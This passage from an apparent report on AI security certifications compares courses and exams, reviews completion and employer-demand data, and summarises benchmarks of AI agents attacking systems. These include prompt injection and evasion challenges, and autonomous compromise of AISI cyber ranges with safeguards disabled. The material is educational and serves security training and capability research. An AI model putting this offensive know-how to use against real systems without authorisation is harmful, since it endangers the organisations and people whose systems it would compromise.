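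| AI Data Attacks | 3 days | 4 | First real obstacle, because of the mathematics |
| Attacking AI: Application and System | 8 hours | 5 | Highly valuable |
| AI Evasion: Foundations | 8 hours | 4 | Good for building intuition |
| AI Evasion: First-Order Attacks | 2 days | 3 | Very hard, worth the struggle |
| AI Evasion: Sparsity Attacks | 3 days | 2 | Very hard, but transformative |
| AI Privacy | 2 days | 1 | Informative, harder than its rating |
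| AI Defense | 2 days | 5 | Strong finish |

Belt and 0xhackerfren agree that the three hardest modules are the one on data attacks and the last two on evasion. The reviewers disagree about whether the effort was worthwhile. 0xhackerfren came to see the mathematics as the most valuable part. The reviewer who gave star ratings found the last two evasion modules draining and the privacy module worse, because each experiment meant retraining a model and waiting for the result. That reviewer says the low rating for the first-order module reflects personal experience, not the quality of the material.

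If a day means eight hours, the estimates add up to about 18.5 days. The five-star modules account for 6.5 of those days. 0xhackerfren took about two months alongside other commitments, which is roughly two and a half hours a day if the estimates are right. Belt doesn't give a total.

Both path reviewers also got help from language models. 0xhackerfren used ChatGPT to explain unfamiliar symbols. The other reviewer went further, using a model to help write the code for a module's final assessment, and considers such help almost mandatory for getting through the path efficiently. The same reviewer offers to help readers get flags. A student who gets most of the code from a model can earn the same badge as one who rebuilds each attack from scratch, while learning much less.

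Even so, the three accounts suggest that a prospective student who has worked in web testing can expect to find the modules on applications and MCP familiar, and should set aside extra time for the mathematics.

### Passing without a course

Some people pass AI security exams without taking a course. The SecOps Group, a security company, sells the Certified AI/ML Pentester exam without training. *Certified AI/ML Pentester Review* is by someone who passed the practical exam after studying alone. A second reviewer, in *Certified AI/ML Pentester*, found the exam fairly straightforward and suggests a weekend of study. This reviewer wouldn't pay full price but thinks the exam is worthwhile at 80% off.

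In *Passed SecAI+ Perfect Score*, a post on a CompTIA forum, a candidate thinks people might pass CompTIA's SecAI+ exam by studying the outline but would miss the skills that matter at work. The candidate credits the 19 applied activities in CompTIA's CertMaster course, which include threat modelling and post-incident analysis. But if people can pass without the activities, a perfect score is poor evidence that the activities worked. The candidate also got the course and exam voucher through an academic partnership, so they didn't weigh the price as an ordinary customer would.

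This makes it hard to judge a provider's teaching by its pass rate, if it ever publishes one. Suppose 70% of a course's students pass the exam. If 60% of all the students could have passed after a few weekends with free labs, the course accounts for at most ten percentage points of the pass rate.

### OSAI and the question of confidence

There are few independent accounts by people who have sat the OSAI exam, partly because OffSec didn't offer a date for it until July. The most detailed account of the course is OffSec's own *Preparing for AI Security Testing Through the OSAI*, a case study of Paul Campbell, who leads an offensive security team at Cisco and joined the early access programme for AI-300.

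Campbell's team ranged from newcomers to people with 10 to 15 years' experience, and nearly everything they were asked to test had some AI in it. Campbell worried that testers would approve AI components without knowing how to assess them. The course gave the team shared terms and methods, and Campbell reports that they now have "a lot more confidence". Team members wanted more time with the material and planned to go on to the certification. Campbell's one reservation was that lab answers are hard to standardise when several approaches can work.

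A shared method probably does help a mixed team, and a manager who watches the testers every week is a better judge than most reviewers. But the case study doesn't report how many weaknesses the testers found before and after the course. Confidence is also an awkward measure, because a tester who misses the poisoned manual and feels sure leaves the shop worse informed than before, without the warning it would get from a tester who admits they may have missed something. Training could create this false confidence if it taught people what to look at without teaching them to find much.

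### How many people finish

When Hack The Box launched the COAE in April, it wrote that "thousands" of people had been studying adversarial machine learning since the path opened. The company's badge pages give a better idea of how far they got, since each shows how many users hold the badge. The counts are undated, but one page has a banner for a 2026 sale, so it is probably from around the start of the year.

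| Badge | Holders |
|---|---|
| Hack The Box's *Fundamentals of AI* | 5,035 |
| Hack The Box's *Introduction to Red Teaming AI* | 1,615 |
| Attacking AI: Application and System, by vautia | 292 |
| Whole path | 430, or 445 on another copy of the page |

Hack The Box released the path in stages, which explains how the last two rows can both be correct even though finishing the path requires finishing every module in it. Hack The Box's *HTB Academy Student Transcript*, one learner's record, lists the path as 100% complete when it had three modules. Another learner got the path badge on 30 January 2025, three days after the launch. People who finished an early version evidently kept the badge when the company added more modules.

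The figure of 292 is therefore more informative. At the time of that count, no more than 292 people could have finished the full path. If the counts date from around the same time, at least 138 badge holders had completed only a shorter version. The badge's date matters to recruiters because a badge from January 2025 may represent a few days of introductory reading.

"Thousands" fairly describes the number of people who started. Many of them may never have intended to finish, since the first module is a general introduction that costs nothing overall. People have also had less time to complete the later modules. Completions have probably risen since April, because COAE candidates must complete the path before the exam. Like Hack The Box, PentesterLab has few completions, showing 161 for the easiest of its 58 AI exercises.

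A reviewer who has finished all 12 modules is one of a few hundred unusually persistent people. A more typical student would have given up when the course introduced gradients, and a review from that student would be very useful to a beginner.

### Who writes reviews

People who pass an exam have more reason to write about it than people who fail. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates pass. If half of those who pass publish an account but only one in 20 of those who fail does, there will be 20 accounts from people who passed and three from people who failed. About 87% of the accounts will then come from people who passed, although only 40% of candidates did.

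Even published stories of failure tend to end well. SANS Institute describes a student in a general security programme whose exam didn't go to plan, and who then won a full scholarship to a conference. A training company is unlikely to feature someone on its website who failed, lost the fee and left the field.

Exam rules limit what honest reviewers can say. Belt explains that Hack The Box lets people publish solutions to retired machines and free modules, but not exam content or solutions to paid modules. The company can revoke a credential, and it reserves the right to identify the person behind an anonymous account. These rules are necessary because published answers would make an exam worthless. But under them, reviewers can describe the length, difficulty and preparation without being able to show readers a task so they can judge whether it resembles real work.

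A reviewer may also earn a commission when readers buy through a link. Readers can look for a disclosure and for referral codes in links to the provider. Finding neither doesn't prove that the reviewer is disinterested, but a review in which the writer describes frustration and gives a module one star is unlikely to be an advertisement.

### Comparisons published by sellers

Many "best certification" articles come from companies that sell one of the options. Kumar's *Top AI Red Team Certification Comparison*, written for Practical DevSecOps, which sells CAISP, ranks CAISP above OSAI and SEC536. Kumar credits the competitors with some strengths, such as OSAI's demanding exam and SEC536's up-to-date labs, but the ranking method is flawed.

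Kumar's main measure is hands-on labs per dollar. CAISP has at least 30 exercises for $1,099, or about $37 each. SEC536 had 10 labs for at least $2,629, or about $263 each, though SANS has since expanded it to 15 labs over three days. Kumar declares CAISP the winner over both SEC536 and OSAI, but gives no number of labs for OSAI, so its ratio can't be calculated. The measure also treats all labs as equal, although one CAISP exercise is to scan model files with a ready-made tool, while AI-300 ends with an attack on a whole simulated company.

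The article contradicts itself on whether CAISP's exam is proctored, which matters to buyers. It advertises the exam as proctored, but later says OSAI's exam is harder partly because proctoring adds pressure that CAISP's exam lacks. It also praises CAISP for having been built in 2026, but a table lists CAISP as "established" and OSAI as "newly launched 2026". According to its title, the article identifies the course that makes people ready for a job, but it gives no evidence about how anyone who took the courses performed.

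Other comparisons have similar conflicts of interest. House (2026), in *Best AI Cybersecurity Certifications for 2026 [Ranked]*, ranks credentials for StationX, a training site that sells its own courses and CompTIA exam vouchers. Securium Academy, a reseller, asks in *OSAI Certification* whether OSAI is the most practical AI security credential people can earn "right now". It published this months before anyone could take the exam, while selling live classes for it.

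These articles are convenient for finding options, but buyers can ignore the ranking and check prices and exam rules with each provider.

### Measured performance without a comparison group

Contest results are more objective than reviews because software records who solved each challenge. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, by Bozdemir and Bertollo, describes a 10-day contest run by Hack The Box and HackerOne, with 11 challenges on manipulating a model's output and extracting sensitive data. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. According to Hack The Box, 98.2% of active teams completed the introductory task and 34.1% completed the final one.

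The spread is useful for measuring skill. Nearly everyone would get full marks on a test made of tasks like the first, so it couldn't distinguish a good course from a bad one. But these figures don't show whether training helped, because they don't compare trained players with untrained ones.

Testing the same learners before and after a course would be better, but still not enough, because they may also improve by practising at work or getting used to the test format. Suppose they find four weaknesses in a practice system before the course and seven in a similar system afterwards. If a group who took no course went from four to six over the same period, the course added only one.

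The providers publicly offer much weaker evidence than this for their AI courses. Neither Hack The Box's launch announcement for the COAE nor OffSec's case study cites a trial comparing trained testers with untrained ones.

### A trial of a commercial course

A useful trial would recruit people who already test websites but haven't studied attacks on AI, and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would take the paid course, another would spend the same number of hours on free labs, and the third would wait until after the trial to study. Comparing the course with no study would show whether it teaches anything. The comparison with free labs matters more to a buyer, because it would show whether the course is worth paying for.

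The test could work like the one proposed earlier for checking exam scores against performance, with hidden weaknesses and judges who don't know which group each tester is in. Each tester would have two days with their own copy of an unfamiliar system, such as the furniture shop's assistant and refund model, with 12 weaknesses spread across the document store, tools, access controls and classifier. All the copies would use the same fixed model, and all the testers the same software, including any AI tools. The researchers would keep the system secret from the course provider so that instructors couldn't prepare students for it.

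A finding would count as valid if it was within the agreed scope, described the harm correctly, and, when the judges repeated it, worked about as often as the tester had reported. Five prompts that exploit the same flaw would count as one finding. Real weaknesses that the researchers hadn't planted would also count. The judges would record false findings separately, because the shop's engineers would waste time on them.

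The researchers should also ask each tester to estimate how many of the 12 weaknesses they missed. If the course group found no more than the others but thought it had missed fewer, the training would have raised confidence without raising skill. These estimates would address the gap in OffSec's case study.

The trial would need to be fairly large. If testers' scores have a standard deviation of about three findings and the course adds two, the researchers would need about 36 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. To detect a gain of one finding, they would need about 142 in each group. A provider testing only a dozen students could easily miss a real benefit.

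The researchers would also have to test people who dropped out of the course and count them in the course group. Suppose half the testers are persistent and would find seven weaknesses with or without training, while the other half would find three. If only the persistent half finished a useless course, its graduates would average seven findings, compared with five for the untrained group. Comparing only graduates with untrained testers would wrongly credit the course with the two extra findings. Few people complete the Hack The Box path, so leaving out dropouts could be the largest source of error.

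Companies that train their staff in batches could run a smaller version at little extra cost by drawing lots for places in the first batch, then testing everyone before the second batch begins. A single security team would be too small to give a clear answer, but several companies could use the same test system and pool their results. OffSec and Hack The Box already sell to teams, so they could organise this among their customers, supplying only the courses they were going to teach anyway.

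## Whether AI can do the exam tasks, and what a pass then shows

AI agents can now take over simulated company networks much like those in the practical exams, and by 2025 they could solve many challenges that involve attacking AI systems. The providers do not appear to have published any model's scores on their own AI exams, so the evidence comes from similar tasks. If a model can pass an exam without human help, a certificate may show little more than that the holder had access to the model.

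### AI agents on Crucible's challenges

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test to the AI-specific parts of the exams. It ran 12 models on 70 challenges from Crucible, Dreadnode's free lab. People can attack Crucible's challenges by hand in a chat window or with their own scripts (*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, 2025), but the models had to write Python code. They started with the same description and sample code as human players. Nearly all the models got ten runs at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per run. A run succeeded if the model submitted the correct flag.

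Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once, but only 46.9% of its runs succeeded. Its success rate was 62% on prompt injection, 60% on injection through RAG, 47.5% on image evasion, 32% on model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) and 26% on exploiting the system around a model. On the challenges that Dreadnode rates as hard, its success rate was 14%. The average run cost $6.70.

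The models also guessed a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet submitted an average of 13.8 wrong flags per run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted 803 in a single run. Wrong flags didn't lower a model's score, but a client would soon lose patience with a tester who reported a dozen nonexistent weaknesses along with one real one.

Dawson and colleagues calculate that the models were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. This comparison is unreliable because the human times almost certainly include periods when nobody was working. The average human time for one challenge is 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days without a break.

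All 12 models are now out of date. Scores on these challenges for models from late 2026 don't seem to be public, so the best recent evidence comes from tests of conventional hacking.

### From single puzzles to whole networks

In the first half of 2026, AI agents did much better on puzzles than on realistic systems. Doroshenko's June newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), lists a score of 96.3% for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's professional capture-the-flag challenges, which are stand-alone puzzles that end in a flag. The model had 12 tries at each challenge. A model with a 24% chance of success per try would get about the same score, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was reliable.

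*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model much less information. In the web tasks, it received only an application's address and had to find the vulnerable pages itself. In the network tasks, it had to spread from one machine to others. The model often missed hidden pages, and its results varied between runs. Hints about where to look doubled its success rate on the web tasks.

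The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges by May. However, those networks had no active defences, and the model started with access to them.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps over five months and didn't deliberately plant a way in. The model starts with a network connection but no account, and has to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the simulated company's research department. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the models received this objective and no other guidance. They ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI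 hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

| Test | What the agent attacked | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange, web tasks | 110 flaws in 15 applications | GPT-5.5 | 16.1%, or 33.0% with hints |
| AgentCyberRange, network tasks | 8 networks with 156 machines | GPT-5.5 | 31.7%, or 46.3% with hints |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 runs |
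| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Industrial control network, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs it completed, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

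Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company in some ways. Its machines had automatic protection, but no staff were watching for intruders, and AISI had to switch off one of Windows' password defences. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on individual network-attack challenges but couldn't break into fully hardened targets.

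OSAI's network is probably easier to hack than Zero Energy, because OffSec plants the weaknesses in it. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy would also have fit within OSAI's 24 hours. But conventional hacking alone isn't enough to pass OSAI, and Zero Energy doesn't test attacks on AI systems. GPT-6.2 Astra would very likely beat the 2025 scores on Crucible, given how far models have advanced since, so it could plausibly pass OSAI with little help. Only OffSec can check this, because the exam is confidential.

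Candidates also may not get the performance AISI measured. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Exam candidates have permission to attack the machines, but their requests may look much like a criminal's, so Astra may refuse them too.

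### The providers' rules on AI

OffSec's March 2026 rule bans chatbots from all its exams except OSEE, an advanced exam on developing exploits. IT Pro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* reported in ChatGPT's early days that the ban covered several of the company's certifications. In the 2026 rule, OffSec says that chatbots are so capable that using one resembles getting help from another person, that entering exam details shares them with a third party, and that candidates would rely on AI instead of applying their own method. The guide to OSCP+, OffSec's general penetration testing exam, says the exam tests skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, "not in automating the process".

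OffSec takes the opposite approach with OSAI. Its guide "strongly" encourages candidates to use AI at every stage of the attack and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely challenging. In October, the exam's FAQ still called effective use of AI "a core part of the assessment". OffSec updated its general conduct rules, the *Academic Policy*, in June, but they don't mention AI.

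The two rules are partly compatible, since a company can reasonably test basic skills without AI and then let experienced testers use it in a more advanced exam. But the confidentiality argument applies equally to both exams, because an OSAI candidate who pastes output from an exam machine into a hosted chatbot shares it with an outside company, just as an OSCP+ candidate would. OffSec evidently accepts the risk of such sharing for OSAI.

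Other training companies are also divided. CyberDefenders' *Exam Rules and Conduct* bans interactive chatbots, for much the same reasons as OffSec. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* lets candidates use AI if they state in their report where, why and how they used it, but they can't use it to generate their answers or replace their own understanding.

Hack The Box doesn't appear to have published a rule on whether COAE candidates may use AI. Candidates for GIAC's and EC-Council's exams should check the current rules before using a chatbot, because permission to consult notes doesn't necessarily include permission to use AI.

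### Whether a pass loses its meaning

Organisers of hacking contests have already argued about whether to allow AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says that the best way to win a contest is now to improve an AI agent instead of learning a subject, and that beginners lose motivation when their peers solve challenges with ChatGPT. A ban makes sense for a contest that people enter to learn and have fun, but employers use exams to judge what someone can do at work, where AI may well be available.

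The argument that a pass has lost its meaning holds only if exam tasks resemble tasks that models have solved, models need little guidance, and employers want people who are skilled without AI help.

The resemblance is good for the network part of OSAI and for prompt injection, but less certain for the rest. Scores on public labs can also overstate how well a model would do in an exam. In *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, admits that it tuned its agents specifically for well-known benchmarks and says that models learn the answers to public labs from their training data. Models are much less likely to have seen a confidential exam. Zero Energy is stronger evidence than the older public puzzles because AISI had only just built it.

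Models seem to need less guidance than they did. In June, GPT-5.5 did much better with hints, which suggests that a tester who knew where to look could have helped it a lot. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only an objective to solve Zero Energy. The two tests are too different to measure the change, but exam designers would be unwise to assume that models still need expert direction.

The premise about unaided skill is the weakest. If a company's testers always work with AI, their unaided skill matters mainly because it may help them direct the AI and notice its mistakes. There are exceptions, such as when a client forbids testers to send its data to an outside model.

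Those who defend AI in exams reply that professionals now work this way, so an exam should test how well candidates direct AI and check its output. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, 2026) provides some support for this view. An agent called ARTEMIS produced submissions comparable in quality to those of the strongest human participants, and some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the AI agents reported more false positives than people did. An agent might report that the furniture assistant had revealed a stranger's order history when the assistant had made up the order. A good tester would check the order against the shop's records before telling the client.

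This reply works only if the exam rewards directing the AI well and checking its work. Suppose 100 people take an exam, and half are skilled testers. The table gives three invented cases.

| Exam | Skilled candidates who pass | Unskilled candidates who pass | Share of passes by skilled candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| AI allowed, and it does nearly all the work | 95% | 85% | 53% |
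| AI allowed, but candidates must direct and check it | 60% | 15% | 80% |

In the second case, an employer who hired only people with the certificate would do barely better than one who picked candidates at random. In the third, the certificate is nearly as informative as one from an exam without AI, and the exam conditions are more realistic. OffSec's warning to candidates who go without AI suggests that AI helps a great deal in OSAI, but it doesn't show which of these two cases is closer to OSAI.

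### How to find out

OffSec could start by giving a current model the exam's objective and no further help. Twenty runs would cost about $3,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. If none passed, OffSec could be fairly confident that the model's chance of passing alone was below about 14%. It would need to repeat the test for each major new model, since GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not indicate how well its successors would do.

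The next step would be to recruit beginners and experienced testers and randomly assign half of each group to take the exam with AI. If beginners with AI passed nearly as often as experienced testers with AI, a pass would be weak evidence of a person's own expertise. A large gap would mean that expertise still mattered. Comparing overall pass rates with and without AI wouldn't be enough, because AI could raise or lower both groups' pass rates without changing the gap between them.

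Even a large gap wouldn't settle whether exams should allow AI. To find out, the researchers would have everyone test an unfamiliar system with AI, as they would at work, and count the real weaknesses and false findings each person reported. If scores from the exam with AI predicted these results better, that would favour OffSec's rule for OSAI. If scores without AI did, the general ban would be the better policy, even for people who use AI every day.

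Until someone does this, it's reasonable to treat an OSAI pass as evidence that a person can get results with AI under supervision, but not that they could carry out the same attacks alone.

### Exams without supervision

A provider can't enforce a ban on AI if nobody watches the candidates. The COAE, which Belt describes as unproctored, gives candidates seven days. In that time, at their median speeds on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra could do nearly four runs in a row and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly 11. Neither result shows that a model could pass the COAE, which also covers poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks. But employers can't rule out that a candidate had help from a model or another person.

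Unsupervised question-based exams are even more exposed to cheating with AI. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, gave 12 models 11,050 multiple-choice questions on general security, and the best, GPT-4o, got 85.42% right. The questions differ from those in any certification exam, but the score is far above GOAA's 67% pass mark, and GPT-4o is now an old model. An exam meant to measure a candidate's own knowledge therefore needs proctoring.

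Proctoring achieves less when the rules allow AI. OffSec's proctors can check a candidate's identity and watch for help from other people, but those checks don't show whether the candidate or the model chose each step. A record of the candidate's conversations with the model would show this. For example, it could show that the candidate spotted a false finding or abandoned a bad plan.

### What a written report still shows

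Exams have long used reports to check that candidates understand their own attacks. A clear report on a complicated attack used to be decent evidence of that understanding, but a model can now write one from the commands and their output. OffSec's OSAI guide doesn't specify whether candidates may have AI write the report.

Some candidates set their own limits on AI use. reatva (2025) advises candidates for Hack The Box's web exam to use AI to polish sentences but not to write the report. TCM Security's disclosure rule is more formal, though it depends on candidates' honesty.

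Examiners could get better evidence from a short interview after the exam. They might ask the candidate why one attack failed, or change the furniture assistant's email tool and ask which steps of the bookcase attack would still work. Someone who had only copied a model's report would struggle to answer. Interviews cost money and make marking less consistent, so a provider might interview only a random sample of candidates.

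An exam could also directly test whether candidates can check an AI's findings. The examiner would give every candidate a copy of the furniture assistant to test and the same AI-written report on it, with ten findings, four of them false. Candidates would have to identify the false findings and show how they knew. They could use any model they liked, and software could mark most of their answers.

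## Whether employers value the credentials: surveys and job adverts

Even a flawed exam can help someone get a job if employers look for it. In surveys, most employers say they value security certifications. But in a 2026 count, only about a quarter of security job adverts named one, and 6.9% required one. None of the large surveys or advert studies gives figures for OSAI+, COAE, COASP or GAIPT. In adverts for AI red team jobs, employers mostly ask for experience.

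### What employers say in surveys

SANS Institute and GIAC surveyed 947 people for SANS Institute's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report* (2026). Certifications were the most common way to check people's skills (64%), ahead of skills tests during hiring (49%). SANS Institute's press release about the survey, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), adds that technical capability was the leading hiring criterion (55%), followed by work experience (46%). A company can care most about technical capability and still use a certification as a quick sign of it.

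The Linux Foundation asked a similar question about IT jobs in general. In its *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026), 76% of respondents considered certifications important for judging a candidate's technical skills, compared with 93% for experience from previous jobs, 87% for a portfolio of past projects and 74% for a degree. Respondents rated each item separately, so they didn't have to choose between a candidate with a certification and one with a portfolio.

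ISC2 (2025) surveyed 929 hiring managers about entry-level and junior security jobs. Of these, 89% would consider an applicant with only an entry-level certification, and 90% would consider one with only IT experience. But 84% also test applicants for these jobs, so most don't rely on a certification alone. BestColleges' *What Cybersecurity Students Will Need to Navigate a Chaotic Job Market* reports that 38% of hiring managers require CISA for entry-level jobs, although this auditing credential takes five years' experience to earn.

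ISC2 later surveyed security professionals instead of employers for its *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator*. Of those surveyed, 67% said vendor-neutral certifications, those not tied to one company's products, had been very impactful in their careers, and 68% said the same of work experience. But everyone surveyed held at least one such certification, so the results leave out people who never bought one because they thought certifications were useless. ISC2 warns that the results don't represent the whole profession.

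| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute, March 2026 | SANS and GIAC, which sell courses and exams | 947 people, 72% of them security leaders | Security certifications in general |
| Gerosa and colleagues, May 2026 | The Linux Foundation, which sells IT training and exams | 400 people who hire, recruit or train IT staff | IT certifications in general |
| ISC2, June 2025 | ISC2, which sells courses and exams | 929 managers with entry-level or junior staff | Certifications for entry-level and junior jobs |
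| ISC2, survey from December 2025 to January 2026 | ISC2 | 1,533 certification holders | Security certifications in general |

None of these organisations asked about AI testing credentials, and all of them sell certifications. Sellers probably find it easier to reach their own customers than other employers, and people who have paid for certifications are more likely to value them. The Linux Foundation reduced this problem by paying an outside company to find some of its respondents.

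Immersive Labs, which sells training that competes with certifications and so benefits if they look ineffective, surveyed more than 570 senior security leaders. According to NIST, almost all their organisations encouraged certifications, but only 32% of the leaders said certifications were effective at mitigating cyber threats. Employers may encourage certifications for other reasons, such as keeping staff or reassuring clients.

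Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022) reports that many managers see no value in a long list of credentials and prefer entry-level applicants who have shown initiative. Dray Agha, a manager at the security company Huntress, told Axios that you need a certification only "when you're specializing". This advice predates the AI testing credentials, but by the same reasoning, an experienced web tester who wants to move into AI has a better reason to buy one than a beginner does.

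### How many adverts name a certification

Programs.com, a website about security careers and training, looked for 20 well-known certifications in 2,694 job listings. Its press release, *Programs.com Releases New Study on Cybersecurity Certification Requirements in 2026* (2026), says that 25.2% of listings named at least one and 6.9% explicitly required one, which is about 27% of the listings that named any. CISSP appeared in 17.6% of all listings. Among the major certifications, employers were most likely to require CompTIA's Security+.

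An academic study, *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (Ullah, Ye and colleagues, 2025), found much higher demand, with 50.2% of 12,161 security adverts expecting some kind of certification. The researchers' search terms included the names of certifications such as CISSP and Security+, which probably raised the figure. They collected the adverts in June and July 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

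Suppose a quarter of all security adverts name a certification. If a researcher collects 500 adverts by searching for job titles, about 125 of them will name one. If the researcher then adds 250 adverts found by searching for certification names, about 375 of the 750 will name one. The share has doubled to 50%, although employers' habits haven't changed.

According to a 2015 report on NIST's website, 35% of security jobs called for a certification, compared with 23% of IT jobs overall. The three studies collected and counted adverts differently, so their figures don't show whether demand has risen or fallen.

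Demand also depends on the job. In Ullah and colleagues' data, OSCP, OffSec's older practical penetration testing certification, accounts for 15% of certification mentions in adverts for testers and 4% in adverts for analysts. Even in adverts for testers, the broader credentials CISSP and CISM appear more often than OSCP.

Only 94 of the study's 3,700 adverts on Dice, an American technology job board, named OSCP (about 2.5%). Even a successful AI testing credential would be hard to detect in a count of all security adverts. If OSAI+ became a tenth as common as OSCP was on Dice, only about seven of the 2,694 listings in the Programs.com study would name it. To measure demand properly, researchers would need to count adverts for people who test AI systems.

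### Demand for AI skills and for AI credentials

Employers increasingly want security staff who know about AI. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) found that 28.5% of security job adverts in the G7 countries asked for AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The report comes from the AI Workforce Consortium, whose members also include Google, IBM, Microsoft and the job site Indeed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*.

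These "AI skills" include much more than testing. For example, an analyst who supervises an AI agent that sorts security alerts needs them too. Among security adverts that the consortium tagged as involving agents, 27% mentioned AI red teaming and 55% mentioned Python automation. The share of all security adverts that mention AI red teaming could be much lower.

A job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, covers AI safety and security more directly. The charity tags each posting with the main skills the job needs. Of the 3,654 postings from March 2023 to March 2026, 18.7% were tagged for information security. At large AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the share was 48.7%. The tags don't cover certifications, and a job tagged for security may not involve testing.

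Privacy job adverts mention AI far more often than they name the matching credential. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analysed 1,143 US privacy adverts from the summer of 2025 in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*. The established privacy credential, CIPP, appeared 373 times. AI was mentioned in 51% of the adverts, but AIGP, the newer credential in AI governance, appeared only 16 times. Even if all 16 mentions were in adverts that mentioned AI, fewer than 3% of those adverts named AIGP.

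Yener and colleagues suggest that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs. These employers may keep the old list of qualifications. But because they searched for privacy job titles, Yener and colleagues could have missed specialist AI governance jobs, where the new credential may be more common. In security testing, companies that have their existing penetration testers test AI systems could also keep the old qualifications.

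### What AI red team adverts ask for

Nobody seems to have published a count of adverts that name OSAI+, COAE, COASP or GAIPT. Few employers have had time to add them, since EC-Council launched COASP only in March, OffSec held its first OSAI exam in July and GAIPT isn't on general sale yet. The consortium's data end in March and Programs.com published its study on 3 June, so neither source could show much about these credentials even if it had covered them.

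Individual adverts give a better idea of what employers accept instead of credentials. The table covers adverts from two AI companies, a consultancy and a bank. Gray Swan tests models for leading AI developers and runs public red teaming competitions.

| Employer and job | Evidence of skill | Certifications named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* | At least seven years of hands-on security testing; experience of attacks on AI systems | None |
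| OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* | Depth in either security or model evaluation; ability to build testing tools | None |
| Gray Swan's *Red Team Engineer* | At least one year in AI red teaming or related research; portfolio; practical assessment | None |
| C-Serv's *AI Security Staff Engineer* (2026) | Considerable production experience; red teaming of AI systems | None |
| Wells Fargo, senior manager in application penetration testing | Three years of hands-on testing and experience of assessing AI systems, both desired | OSCP, GPEN, CISSP and five others, all desired |

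The two OpenAI jobs call for much of what the courses teach. For the engineering job, OpenAI wants experience of prompt injection, unsafe tool use and confused-deputy attacks, which make up most of the bookcase attack. OpenAI wants its red team specialist to build tests that others can repeat, and to judge whether a dangerous result is reliable. A good course could help with both jobs, although neither advert mentions a course or certification.

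Gray Swan says it cares more about "what you can do than your credentials". It counts experience as a competitor in its own contests as a plus, asks for a link to a portfolio, and contacts three to five references. The consultancy C-Serv wants reports that auditors can use, with each weakness matched to the client's security standards. The course syllabuses include little about reporting, which puts applicants who have relied on them at a disadvantage. In a second advert, *AI Security Consultant* (2026), C-Serv asks for someone to test production systems, "not lab demos".

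Banks are hiring for this work too. Citi advertised in August for an *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Offensive Security Analyst* (2026). JPMorgan Chase's preferred qualifications for a *Red Team Lead Security Engineer* include experience with tools such as PyRIT and contributions to open-source security projects. Wells Fargo, in a second advert, asks for knowledge of prompt injection and counts OSCP and four other practical testing certifications "or equivalent" as a plus.

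The words "or equivalent" could cover OSAI+ or COAE, but an applicant would have to persuade the bank that the credential is equivalent. Both Wells Fargo adverts closed before OffSec's first OSAI exam, so no applicant could have held OSAI+.

At least one employer seems to want a credential. OpenTrain AI's *AI Red Team Engineer for LLMs* (2025) offers part-time contract work at $40 an hour, and its web address includes the words "security certification required". An employer that hires contractors worldwide may have little time to check each person's experience, so a certification could be a convenient filter.

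These adverts are examples, not a random sample. Even if half of all AI red team adverts named a certification, there would be about a 6% chance that none of four chosen at random did. The adverts do show that someone can qualify for well-paid AI testing jobs without an AI testing credential.

### Why surveys and adverts disagree

Managers lose nothing by calling certifications important in a survey, but requiring one in an advert rules out every good applicant who lacks it. This partly explains why 76% of hiring managers call certifications important while 6.9% of adverts require one.

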